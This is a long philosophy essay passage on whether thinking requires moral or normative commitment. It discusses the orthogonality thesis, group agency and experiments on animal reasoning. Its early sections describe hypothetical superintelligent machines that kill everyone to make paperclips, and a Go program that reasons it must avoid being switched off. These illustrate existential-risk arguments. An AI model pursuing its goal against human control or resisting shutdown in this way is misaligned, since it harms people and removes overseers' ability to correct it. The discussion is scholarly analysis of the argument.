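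The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because philosophers often build more into it. A man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays may be irrational, as Parfit argues, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom makes a similar point about morality. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a system might plan superbly while lacking whatever it takes to grasp them.

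Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a slightly narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns how its surroundings work and chooses whatever will bring it the most reward. The model works the same way whatever we reward. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines an agent with similar powers designing an ordinary machine to pursue the agent's goal. Anyone who rejects his thesis would have to say that even this designer must fail for some goals.

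He also points to how much human goals vary. People have been saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". If we could build a machine as intelligent as a person, he sees no reason we couldn't give it any goal that some person has had.

His best argument concerns an oracle, a machine that does nothing but answer questions accurately, including questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. We could connect the oracle to a much simpler machine built to maximize paperclips. The simple machine asks the oracle which of its possible actions would lead to the most paperclips, and takes that action. Together they pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. We could replace paperclips with any other goal without making the oracle's answers less accurate. So if some goals are incompatible with great intelligence, accurate oracles can't exist, and it is hard to see why they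 couldn't.

The argument separates knowing what will happen from wanting it to happen, and doesn't rely on a theory of reasons. But it may not describe a single mind that thinks well and wants paperclips, because the knowledge is in the oracle and the goal is in the simple machine. Consulting the oracle doesn't make its knowledge part of the machine's mind. This wouldn't trouble Armstrong, who says that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" for what he means, and that what goes on inside the agent doesn't matter as long as it achieves its goals.

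*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against inferring that hostile machines are likely from the claim that they are possible. That distinction matters for deciding how worried to be, but a claim about what every thinker must be like is false if even one exception is possible.

### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Armstrong's preference for "efficiency" is close to a concern that Müller and Cannon (2021) raise in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They examine a common argument that superintelligent machines could wipe out humanity. It combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that such machines will one day be beyond our control. They think this premise requires general intelligence, the many-sided kind that people have, while orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given end. If so, the argument uses "intelligence"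 in two senses, and its conclusion does not follow.

A person with general intelligence can step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine a superhuman program for the board game Go. People who fear such a program suppose it will work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that it might win more often if it killed everyone. To have these thoughts, it must have stepped back from the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would step back that far but never consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

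Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could consider changing its goal, but would need some standard for comparing goals. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, and switching would normally mean fewer of them, so it doesn't switch.

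A machine whose goal is paperclips could change that goal in special circumstances. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts ecosystems as its goal. If the first machine obeys, the second will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The first machine calculates that more paperclips will exist if it gives up its goal, so it does.

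Häggström is less convincing about how the Go machine would understand a sentence such as "keeping a promise is better than breaking it". He says that to the machine "better" means "leading to more wins", so it would rightly judge the sentence false. But someone who cares only about Go can still know what the rest of us mean by "better". Häggström gives a simpler answer a little later. The machine could be an amoralist that agrees killing everyone would cause great suffering, and replies that it cares about Go.

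He then says that intelligence alone would make the machine moral only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical but doesn't rule out that all three are true. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent agent can keep a fixed final goal, which is part of what his opponents deny.

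Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could ask whether its goals were worth having, but this doesn't settle how it would answer. People normally revise their goals in light of other things they care about. The adult who lets a child win a game, for example, does so because she is fond of the child, or at least doesn't want the child to cry. But a thinker could care about many things without caring about anyone else.

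### Which of the four claims is false

The orthogonality thesis doesn't count against the two weaker claims from the start, about assessability and about commitment to norms of reasoning. Bostrom needs a standard of good planning to call a machine intelligent, so he assumes we can assess it by that standard. His thesis leaves open whether the machine also holds itself to it.

The thesis contradicts the good conduct claim, that reasoning well makes a mind treat others well. If reasoning well means predicting and planning well, then a mind could do it superbly and still kill us all to make paperclips. We could avoid the contradiction if we define reasoning well to include responding to moral reasons, but that would make the claim true by definition.

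The thesis contradicts the moral commitment claim only if the machine is a thinker with no moral commitments. If the machine regarded its killings as wrongs it had to put right, it would have a goal besides paperclips, so a machine that wants only paperclips has no moral commitments. But it may not be a thinker. On the account we have been using, thinkers hold themselves answerable to norms of reasoning, and Bostrom and Armstrong don't argue that a superb planner must do that.

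Caligula takes back a conclusion when he finds that the evidence doesn't support it, and thinks he was wrong to have drawn it. So anyone who holds that a thinker must have moral commitments has to either find a contradiction in him that nobody has yet found or deny that he is thinking.

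## The objection that the claim excludes non-human agents by definition

Denying that Caligula thinks would save the claim about moral commitment. But by the same reasoning, anyone could deny that a dog, a Martian or a robot thinks without examining one. This is the exclusion objection, and it has two forms that are easy to confuse.

In its counterexample form, the objection is that some beings plainly think but have no normative commitments, so the claim is false. A dog watches its ball roll under the sofa, can't reach it from the front, and goes round to the back. It seems to think the ball is under there, and it doesn't seem to hold itself answerable to anything. A defender can reply that the dog isn't really thinking, but then each side is just insisting on its own view.

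The method form is a complaint about that reply. We would have to find out whether dogs think, and we can't do that with a definition. The complaint could be fair even if the claim is true. Someone who decides that his neighbour is a spy because quiet people are spies hasn't learnt anything, even if he happens to be right.

Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, raises the method form of the objection against Brandom. Roden is interested in posthumans, the non-human agents that technology might one day make out of us or our machines. He objects to an argument that runs roughly as follows. Every agent must meet certain conditions, and any agent that knows it is an agent can work out what those conditions are. We know that we are agents, so we can say now that posthuman agents will meet the same conditions. For Brandom, this means that they will talk and hold one another to norms. Roden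 would rather settle the question by experience, perhaps by making some posthumans.

The weak point is the idea that an agent can learn what agency requires from its own case. I know that I am alive, but that doesn't tell me whether everything alive must have DNA. Roden's alternative also rests on assumptions, because nobody can look for strange agents without some idea of what would count as finding one.

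### When a definition is fair

In 2022 a California appeals court ruled that bumblebees could be protected as fish, because the law defined "fish" to include invertebrates. This definition is a stipulation, and it does no harm as long as nobody infers from it that bumblebees have gills.

"Water is H<sub>2</sub>O" is different because people could point to water long before chemists discovered what the samples had in common. That discovery justifies excluding other substances. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but consists of something else, which he called XYZ. If Putnam was right, a chemist who says that XYZ isn't water is reporting a consequence of what water turned out to be.

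Whether "minds are committed to norms" could be a discovery of this sort depends on the samples. Philosophers who favour the claim nearly always start from adult humans making assertions and giving reasons, and they may well be right about what those people have in common. But a chemist who sampled only seawater would find salt in every sample, and would be wrong to conclude that anything without salt isn't water. Likewise, a feature shared by these adults may not be one that every mind must have.

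In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block distinguishes two versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes people wince and worry. Some functionalists offer this as an analysis of what the word "pain" means, and others as a scientific hypothesis about what pain is. The two versions need different evidence. We can likewise ask whether the claim that minds are committed to norms is an analysis of what the word "mind" means or a scientific hypothesis about what minds are.

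If the claim is about the meaning of "think", it has to fit how competent speakers use the word, and they all regularly say things like "the dog thinks it's going for a walk". A defender can answer that this is loose talk, like saying that the car doesn't want to start. That might be right, but we would need a reason for classing the dog with the car. If the claim is instead a hypothesis, its defenders should be able to describe an observation that would count against it.

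Many defenders of the claim would say that they have an argument for excluding non-human agents, as Davidson did. As Roden sets it out, Davidson held that to believe something is to hold it true, that this requires grasping that one might be mistaken, and that grasping this requires a concept of belief, and therefore language. If the argument were sound, excluding the dog would be as legitimate as denying that XYZ is water. The problem is the second step. A dog can be mistaken about where its ball is without having any idea that it can be mistaken. The objection that the exclusion is made by definition therefore doesn't apply to Davidson, and critics have to rely on the counterexample.

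The method form does apply to someone who has no such argument, or whose argument has failed, but who keeps using the criterion. One way to tell whether someone is doing this is to ask what would change her mind. She might describe, without mentioning norms, something she expects only thinkers to be able to do, such as combining two facts learnt on different days to solve an unfamiliar problem. If a creature then did this and showed no sign of treating its own errors as errors, she would have to reconsider. If she replied that it can't have been real problem-solving because the creature wasn't committed to anything, her criterion would be a stipulation, even if it hadn't started as one.

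It is hard to see how Wolfendale could refuse this test, since he thinks reason can revise anything, including the concept of a mind.

### Bolivia and the snakes

Block calls a theory of mind chauvinist if it excludes things that have minds, and liberal if it includes things that don't. An example of a chauvinist theory is that pain is identical to a certain state of the human brain, which implies that a creature with no brain can't be in pain, however much it seems to be.

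Functionalists had accused their rivals of chauvinism, which is denying minds to systems that have them. Block argued that functionalists couldn't avoid both this fault and the opposite one, attributing minds to systems that lack them. If having a mind requires only that a system's inputs, inner states and outputs be related in the right pattern, then a rich enough hobbyist could give Bolivia's economy mental states by taking it over and arranging its finances to fit the pattern. Block thinks that if anything is certain here, it's that Bolivia's economy couldn't have them. So the theory has to be more specific about inputs and outputs. But if it requires outputs such as moving arms and legs, it excludes any intelligent creature built like a snake. It might even exclude a person so badly burned that she can communicate only by changing her brain waves in Morse code. Block says it is up to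 functionalists to produce a description that avoids both faults, though he doesn't claim to have proved that none could.

The claim about norms faces the same dilemma. If it requires a thinker to recognize its errors as errors, it seems to exclude the dog unfairly. A weaker version would require only that a creature adjust what it does to how well things are going, but a good central heating system does some of that.

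Both charges depend on cases that we are surer about than we are about the theory. The dog is a less certain case than the Bolivian economy, since some serious philosophers have denied that dogs have beliefs, while nobody seems to have argued that the economy has a mind. Still, we should compare our confidence about the dog with our confidence in the premises that would exclude it. It seems much more likely that the dog has some belief about where its ball is than that every step of any derivation we have looked at is correct.

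### What defenders can say, and what it costs

The simplest answer is that the claim concerns only sapient beings, or persons, and so doesn't apply to dogs. This fits Brandom and removes most counterexamples. But then the claim no longer covers everything that has a mental life, and it is less surprising, because most people already believe that ethics is part of being a person. The restriction also doesn't help with Caligula, who counts as sapient because he uses concepts.

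Defenders might say instead that commitment comes in degrees. This would make room for animals such as dogs. It would also help explain how commitment began, which is hard to do if a sharp line separates creatures that have it from those that don't. Brandom agrees that speakers descended from animals that couldn't speak, and that this happened by a natural process. He suggests that norms could have begun with creatures that punished some acts and let others pass. A ticket-taker, for example, makes the ticket-holder entitled to go in by treating her as entitled.

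Roden, drawing on Hattiangadi, argues that this can't work if the ticket-taker is only disposed to open the door. Opening it for a woman with a ticket fits the rule "admit anyone with a ticket". It also fits "admit anyone with a ticket who was born within five miles", and even "admit nobody", if he has just broken that rule by mistake. His behaviour doesn't determine which rule applies. Adding that he judges her to be entitled would determine it, but would also mean that he could already think before there were any norms.

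If commitment comes in degrees, rough norms and rough thoughts could have developed together, each making the other a little more definite. This is easier to believe than the alternatives, though it isn't yet an explanation. But a defender who accepts degrees can no longer say that the dog falls on the wrong side of a sharp line, and has to say what degree of commitment the dog has. Creatures might also go a long way towards being committed reasoners before any of them had a moral commitment.

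Another answer is that the criterion can't be prejudiced, because it doesn't depend on biology. Wolfendale complains in a 2026 interview that philosophers have made the body almost sacred, and in his essay for Aeon he hopes for machines that "might join us in the pursuit of truth, beauty and right". So the criterion excludes no kind of being in principle, but in practice it may exclude every animal that has ever lived except humans.

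Ignoring biology also removes an advantage that animals would otherwise have. In *Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom says that for Sellars's purposes it makes no essential difference to knowledge whether a thing that responds reliably to red is a sentient organism or an artefact. A parrot trained to squawk "red" therefore gets no credit for being able to see and feel. Block suggests a similar division among theories of consciousness. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he thinks theories about computation will tend to favour AI systems over simple animals such as insects, while theories about what lies beneath the computation may favour the animals.

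### Silicon and carbon

Newson makes this objection most pointedly in *Artificial reason*, the 2026 review of Wolfendale's book. Newson asks why we should keep a prejudice against our fellow carbon-based creatures if we want none against silicon minds.

Wolfendale could say that it isn't a prejudice, because he gives machines and animals the same test and the animals fail. An examiner who fails most of the class isn't necessarily biased. Newson's answer is to ask what the test is. Wolfendale says that language is what allows reasoners to go on revising their commitments without limit. That ought to put language models ahead of dogs and newborn babies. But he also says that language models don't understand the reasons they produce, and only mimic the patterns, as a trained parrot does. So producing language isn't enough to pass. Newson suggests that he may have in mind some particular way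 of organising a mind, which human brains have and language models lack. If so, we can't tell who has it just by listening for speech, and Wolfendale's confidence that no animal has it starts to look unsupported. (He is confident enough to have argued against vegetarianism.)

This objection seems right, and it repeats the method objection. Wolfendale might still be correct about animals, but he would need to say what the organisation does, and then somebody would have to check whether crows or apes have anything like it. Weininger's dismissal of women shows how badly a philosopher can go wrong when he is sure of the result and doesn't check it.

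Newson proposes keeping the links that Wolfendale draws between autonomy, norms and reason, but dropping the sharp boundary. Evolution might have produced many kinds of reasoner at different points on a continuum of growing autonomy. Some theorists would start that continuum with very simple organisms. Wolfendale is enthusiastic about predictive processing, the idea that minds work by predicting what will happen and correcting their errors, and Newson points out that many people in that field find the same process in all living matter. On that view, even a slime mould creeping towards a pool of glucose would have a faint sense that the glucose is good and that it should go and get it.

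That "should" can mislead. A slime mould that misses the glucose has failed by a standard we can apply to it, and feedback may guide it to try another direction, but there is no sign that it holds itself to any standard. If the continuum is supposed to be one of reasoners, starting it with slime moulds makes it liberal in Block's sense. Newson doesn't need to start there, because the case for including some animals doesn't depend on including moulds.

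### Owing things to the mindless

Finally, defenders of the claim reply that even if animals don't have minds, cruelty to them would not be justified, because we can have duties to a being that has none itself, such as a newborn baby. They think people dislike excluding animals because they fear how animals would be treated as a result.

In *Interacting with Animals*, Korsgaard gives the best reason for thinking so. An animal that is aware of the world experiences its own condition as good or bad for itself. Korsgaard calls this natural good, and thinks that moral good and bad exist only because there are beings for whom things can be naturally good or bad. These beings are animals, including us. A fox in a trap is therefore among the beings morality is fundamentally about, even though it has no obligations.

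This protects moral patients, but it doesn't answer the objection that the claim denies them minds. It also creates a problem for anyone who holds the claim in its widest form, that nothing without norms has a mind. On this account, the fox deserves our concern because it is aware of the trap and being in it is bad from its point of view, and these are facts about a mind. Korsgaard can say this consistently because her derivation is about agents who act on principles. Someone who holds the widest claim can't use her answer, since it assumes that the fox has a mind.

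### A company and a dog

Organisations are a good test of the criterion because nobody had them in mind when framing it. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) asks who or what can be held responsible, and says we shouldn't settle this by stipulation. He sets out general conditions that ordinary adults meet, then checks what else meets them.

List starts with intentional agents, which represent how things are, have goals, and act on their representations to pursue those goals. Even a thermostat can qualify. An agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can also make judgments about right and wrong and be guided by them, has access to the information it needs, and has control over what it does. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes a similar set of conditions from List's earlier book with Philip Pettit, including the further condition that the agent must face a choice between doing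 right and wrong. List thinks some animals are intentional agents but can't make moral judgments, which is why we don't hold them responsible. He thinks a company could meet every condition if people set it up properly.

The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry, sank while leaving Zeebrugge in 1987, and nearly two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was careless about safety at every level, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that came close to matching the disaster. A better company might have a safety board that can stop any sailing. The board might learn that crews have been leaving port before the doors are shut, record this as a breach of what the company owes its passengers, and change the procedure, even though nobody has been hurt or has complained. If an individual did this, we would call it moral commitment.

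An example from List makes it harder to maintain the natural objection that only the board members are committed and that talk of the company is shorthand. Three judges must decide whether a man is liable for breach of contract, which requires that he did the act, that the contract forbade it, and that the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so each thinks he isn't liable. But each condition is accepted by two judges out of three. If the court votes on the conditions separately and reasons from the results, it will find him liable. None of the judges believes that he is, so the verdict belongs to the court itself, as does any duty to explain it.

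So the company may qualify while the chairman's dog does not. Dai contrasts List and Pettit's view of agency, which is about what an agent can do, with the view that an agent decides according to its own desires. The dog seems to fit the second view better than the company does, and most of us would also say that the dog, not the company, has a mind. The criterion therefore seems both chauvinist in excluding the dog and liberal in admitting the company.

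A defender can say that commitment is necessary for a mind but not sufficient, and that the company lacks something else, most obviously feeling, which the dog has. Or she can say that the company's commitments are borrowed, because every judgment it makes depends on some person's thinking. That is true, just as a court couldn't reach verdicts without judges. But Brandom can't easily make this reply, since he thinks that nobody can be committed without other people. He may have to accept that a well-run ferry company is sapient unless he distinguishes needing others to recognise one's commitments from needing them to do one's thinking.

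### Strong, weak and in between

The claim therefore faces a dilemma. If it is read strongly, to mean that a mind must acknowledge some moral norm as binding on itself, it is about ethics but excludes dogs, babies, the coherent Caligula and anyone else who reasons well and doesn't care about morality. If it is read weakly, to mean that a mind need only be guided by some standard of success, it includes dogs and babies, but the standard could be as simple as getting a ball out from under the sofa, which nobody would call ethics.

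One possible requirement in between is sensitivity to how one treats others. A puppy that bites too hard in play and eases off when its playmate yelps might have it. This requirement would be recognisably about ethics, and many social animals could meet it. It would still exclude Strawson's weather-watchers and a solitary animal that was good at solving problems, and living alone doesn't seem to mean lacking a mind. The puppy's response to the yelp may also be no more than guidance.

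A better candidate is the claim that thinkers can become moral. Someone who can cross out 44 because it was the wrong answer can already hold herself to a standard when nobody makes her. Perhaps anyone who can do that for sums could come to do it for promises. On this reading, reasoning supplies an ability that moral commitment needs, without guaranteeing the commitment itself. The thief could reason without being moral, and it would still make sense to argue with him.

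This may well be true of most people, but if moral commitment also requires some capacity for concern, a thinker might be able to correct itself but unable to use that ability in this way. It also applies only to those who can treat a mistake as their own. Whether any animals can do so is an empirical question that we can't settle by interpreting the claim.

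## Animals and infants

The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that dogs think, using the example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up into the oak. He reasoned that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson retells the story in his essay "Rational Animals" and denies that the dog thinks. If Davidson is right, the dog is no counterexample to the claim that every thinker is committed to norms.

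One of Davidson's doubts is about what exactly a dog believes when it seems to think a cat is in an oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree in sight, but nothing the dog does could show that it believes one and not the other. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that even if beliefs and sentences both have precise contents, it doesn't follow that only language could make a belief precise. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so precise. A toddler who says there's a doggy in the garden, for example, may have no view about whether foxes count as doggies.

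Davidson's main argument is that anything with beliefs has the concept of belief, and anything with that concept has language, so anything with beliefs has language.

Davidson supported the first step by appealing to surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I notice that my belief was false. To notice that, I need the idea of a belief as something that can be false.

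Roskies thinks the argument works only if "the concept of belief" changes meaning partway through. The phrase might mean the full adult understanding that other people can be wrong. Psychologists test for this by moving a toy while someone is out of the room and asking a child where that person will look. On the usual account, children pass at about four. But a two-year-old can say "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be very odd to say she has no beliefs. So on this meaning the first step is false.

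The phrase might instead mean only a sense that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson's remarks about surprise suggest this meaning, but it makes the second step doubtful, because babies seem to be surprised long before they talk. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the babies looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two.

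Davidson could say that staring isn't surprise in his sense. A baby might stare because the scene doesn't match what she expected, without thinking that she had been wrong. This seems a fair reply to Roskies, but it makes the first step harder to defend. If a baby can expect two toys without having the concept of an expectation, we need a reason to deny that she believed there were two toys. Davidson can't argue that she had no such belief because she lacks the concept of belief, since the first step is supposed to prove that belief requires that concept.

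He also thought that people come to see the world as independent of them only by comparing their reactions to it with someone else's. Roskies points out that this comparison doesn't obviously require speech, since one dog can look where another is looking and find nothing there.

Some chimpanzees may come closer to what Davidson required. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees chose between two cups, one of which had food under it, and could then swap their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They swapped more often when a barrier had stopped them from seeing where the food went, so their doubts about their guesses guided what they did. But they may not have thought of a guess as something that can be false, because an animal can hesitate without knowing why.

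### Reasons of their own

Davidson began with belief. Several of his critics begin with action, where animals have a better case. Hans-Johann Glock argues that the reason for which someone acts is usually a fact about the world and not a state of her mind. A woman takes an umbrella because it is raining. In the same way, a chimpanzee can climb a tree because there are figs in it, and it doesn't need the concept of a reason to do so. Maria Alvarez replied in 2022 that acting for a reason takes more complicated thought than any animal is capable of, as Niederl reports in *Why did the chicken really cross the road?*

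In an earlier paper, *Practical Animal Reasoning* (2021), Niederl goes further than Glock and argues that, by Glock's own criteria for having a concept, animals can think of reasons as reasons. That would bring them much closer to commitment. But if sorting good clues from bad ones is enough to have the concept of a reason, then many animals have it, and having it is no longer much evidence that they hold themselves to anything.

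Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, proposes more cautiously that animals can have reasons that work in one setting but not in others. She calls such abilities islands of practical rationality. She imagines a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, and works out that A outranks C. The same monkey might be unable to work out that if one fig tree has more fruit than a second, and the second more than a third, the first has more than the third. Hurley offers this only as a possibility.

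Her evidence from rats shows that the islands can be odd. Rats keep going to the place where food usually arrives even if going there stops the food from coming. But they press a lever less once pressing it no longer produces food, so they seem to press it to get food. If experimenters make the rats associate sugar with nausea, the rats immediately go less often to where the sugar arrives, but they keep pressing the lever for sugar until they come across it again.

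Frege thought logic was special because it covers every subject. By that standard, Hurley's monkey doesn't have logic, because it makes inferences only about rank. But it may still be reasoning, since how well people reason also depends on the subject. Hurley mentions the claim that people are much better at spotting a broken rule when somebody is cheating than when the rule has the same form but nobody is cheating.

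Hurley accepts that an animal has reasons only if it can make mistakes. On her view, a thermostat can't make mistakes because nothing determines whether it is pursuing one target badly or another target well. She argues that animals can, because they are more complicated and evolution has given their abilities functions that they can fail to serve. She admits that this argument isn't conclusive, but points out that having concepts wouldn't solve the problem. If a person makes an inference about rank but fails to make the same inference about fruit, we can still ask whether they
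 have broken a general rule or followed a narrower one.

This is enough for norms to guide a rat and for us to assess the rat by them, but not for commitment, because a rat can be wrong, judged by what its abilities are for, without the error mattering to it as an error.

Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, approaches the question through self-consciousness. A bird that bends a wire to reach food has to represent a hook that doesn't exist yet and connect it with what it wants. Hegarty argues that if the bird works this out for itself, and isn't just following an evolved routine, it probably represents itself too, though without a concept of itself.

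He compares this to the part that thoughts about "I" play in human action. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him he was making a mess. Perry stopped only when he realised that he was the shopper. No description of that shopper would have made him stop unless he also thought "that's me".

Hegarty's conclusion depends on finding a bird that really innovates. Betty the crow is a doubtful case, since wild crows of her species bend tools too. Hegarty's later paper, *Cocka-Tooling Around* (2026), argues that Goffin's cockatoos are a better case because they solve some new problems in thought. But even a self-conscious cockatoo might not be committed to anything, just as Perry could have realised that he was making the mess and decided to leave it for the staff.

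Korsgaard thinks humans differ in kind from other animals. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she argues that animals act, and that many are intelligent, meaning they can learn how things in the world are connected and use what they learn. A hare that runs from a fox acts for its own good, but it can't ask whether the fox is a good reason to run. Korsgaard calls creatures "rational" only if they can examine and judge the grounds of their own beliefs and actions. We still owe the hare moral concern, but it isn't an appropriate target of praise or blame. Borchert and Dewey note that her account of responsibility also excludes many human beings.

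Korsgaard's hare is therefore guided, but it isn't committed to either logic or ethics, because it can't step back and evaluate what guides it. So if she is right about animals, they can't show that a mind can be committed to one without the other.

### The stone in the box

Experiments can help show whether any animal can step back. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, suggest looking for responses to what philosophers call undermining defeaters, which are reasons to trust your evidence less. For example, if you saw apples in the cupboard this morning and then learn that somebody put a hallucinogenic pill in your coffee, you should trust your memory of the apples less, although you have no new evidence that the cupboard is empty. Blakey and colleagues argue that to respond to an undermining defeater, a creature has to identify its evidence as evidence and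 judge that it may be misleading. That is very close to what Korsgaard says animals can't do.

In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published a study in *Science* that tested chimpanzees in this way. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*, they ran five experiments on groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. They hid food in one of several containers, gave a chimpanzee a clue, let it choose, then gave it another clue and let it choose again. Seeing the food counted as a strong clue and hearing it rattle as a weak one. The chimpanzees usually changed their minds only when the new clue was stronger. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* adds that the chimpanzees were more likely to switch for new information than for a clue that repeated what they already knew.

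The last experiment used defeaters. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of this research, describes a test of them on 22 chimpanzees. A chimpanzee hears something rattle in a box and picks that box. The experimenter then takes out either a stone, which would explain the noise, or a leaf, which wouldn't. In another version, the chimpanzee sees food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then reveals either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen. The leaf is a good control for the possibility that they switched just because the experimenter had taken something out of the box.

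Engelmann told Scientific American that this is very hard to explain without "some notion of reflection" (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*). But there may be a simpler explanation. A chimpanzee hears a rattle and pictures an apple rolling about in the box. When it sees the stone, it pictures a stone rolling about instead. It has corrected its view of the box without thinking about evidence. Christopher Krupenye, who wasn't involved in the study, thinks it possible that chimpanzees think mainly in pictures.

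On either explanation, this is excellent evidence that norms of evidence guide chimpanzees, and much better than what we have for Malcolm's dog. The behavior could also be an early form of commitment. But the chimpanzees wanted the food, whereas the woman who crossed out 44 had nothing to gain by correcting her sum.

Other research makes it a little more likely that apes and young children examine their reasons. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that when new evidence conflicts with equally strong old evidence, both check again, starting where they first thought the reward was. Apes did this more when the physical evidence conflicted, and children did it more when another child disagreed with them.

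*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* also describes a test in which a competitor chose the opposite box. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had looked inside before choosing, but not what it had seen. Chimpanzees gave way more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. The result was barely statistically significant (p = .043). If it holds up, chimpanzees treat others as sources of information, but we treat barometers that way too, without being answerable to them. Schleihauf thinks humans are special because "we give and ask for reasons", which closely echoes Sellars.

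The results for dogs, pigs and small children are less impressive. Blakey and colleagues tested 39 dogs, 21 pigs and 36 two-year-olds with two human informants. One always indicated the screen with the reward behind it, while the other was right half the time, which is no better than chance with two screens. The informants signalled first by crouching, then by lifting something, then by making a sound. An animal or child that had realised one informant was unreliable should have distrusted that person's new signals from the start.

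When the two informants competed, none of the groups favoured the reliable one. Subjects chose it in 49.78 per cent of trials, about the rate expected by chance. They did follow both informants less as the experiment went on, so they may have concluded that both were unreliable, or just become unsure what to do. Blakey and colleagues didn't test adults, so the task may simply have been hard. But the two-year-olds did no better than the pigs at telling the informants apart, which is a reason to be wary of making such a test a requirement for having a mind.

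### Watching an infanticide

We also need to know whether animals hold one another to any standards. In *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide* (2015), Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues showed videos to 17 chimpanzees in two Swiss zoos. Some clips showed unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking and killing an infant. Others showed chimpanzees hunting a small monkey, adults fighting, or chimpanzees cracking nuts. The researchers used strangers because an animal that reacts to a threat against its own family may just be protecting its own interests.

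On the first showing, the chimpanzees watched the screen for about 27 per cent of the infanticide clip and only 6 to 8 per cent of each of the others. Novelty doesn't explain this, since both groups had seen newborns killed and neither had seen a hunt. Mothers with young infants didn't watch longer than the rest. The infants' screams in the clip may have drawn a few extra glances, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

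Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees may have a "proto social norm" against harming infants, meaning that they respond to the harm itself and not just to a trigger such as a scream. The researchers distinguish this from a collective norm, which requires knowing that the whole community shares the expectation. They think only humans have collective norms.

Looking times don't seem enough to infer even a proto norm. We look longer at what we don't expect, and we can expect that nobody will do something without thinking that nobody should. Commuters would stare at a man who walked backwards through the station, without thinking he had wronged anyone. The chimpanzees also didn't seem upset, since they scratched, yawned and paced no more during the infanticide clip than during the others. One female, Xindra, made 88 per cent of the threats at the screen, and she threatened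 it most during the infanticide. The researchers suggest that chimpanzees may notice such violations anywhere but get upset about them only in their own group.

Evidence from wild chimpanzees is mixed. Observers have seen them scream, protest and take real risks to defend a mother and her infant. But *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* describes a morning in 2016 when a male called Frank took a six-day-old infant from its mother, Irene, and began to eat it. None of the three other adult females in the party intervened.

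*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that in the largest observational study of punishment by outsiders, outsiders intervened in only 14 of 175 observations. In an experiment described in *The emergence of human prosociality*, dominant chimpanzees punished thieves who took their own food but not those who took another chimpanzee's, even when the victim was a relative. These chimpanzees were defending their own interests, and it isn't clear that they were also enforcing a rule.

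One response is to stop asking what the animals have in mind. *In search of animal normativity*, a 2024 paper by Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, including Kristin Andrews, proposes this. It defines a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". For example, young monkeys in one troop might stop taking food from their elders because they get bitten for it, while young monkeys in the next troop take it freely. A researcher can record this difference without deciding whether any monkey thinks taking food is wrong.

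This is a sensible way to organise research because it lets people collect evidence before they agree on a theory. It doesn't establish commitment, and it isn't meant to. A monkey that keeps its hands to itself for fear of being bitten is following a pattern that others maintain, so their reactions guide its behaviour. But it may not object if the pattern lapses as soon as its elders fall asleep.

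The psychologist Cecilia Heyes divides human norms into three parts (described in Monsó and Moore 2023, *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*). People act to win approval, they reward what they like and protest at what they don't, and they say what is appropriate. Some animals plainly do something like the first two. If commitment depends on saying what is appropriate, no animal has commitments. But a creature might hold itself to a standard before it can say so, as Ginsborg's child does when she finds a coloured object in the wrong pile.

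### Cucumber and grapes

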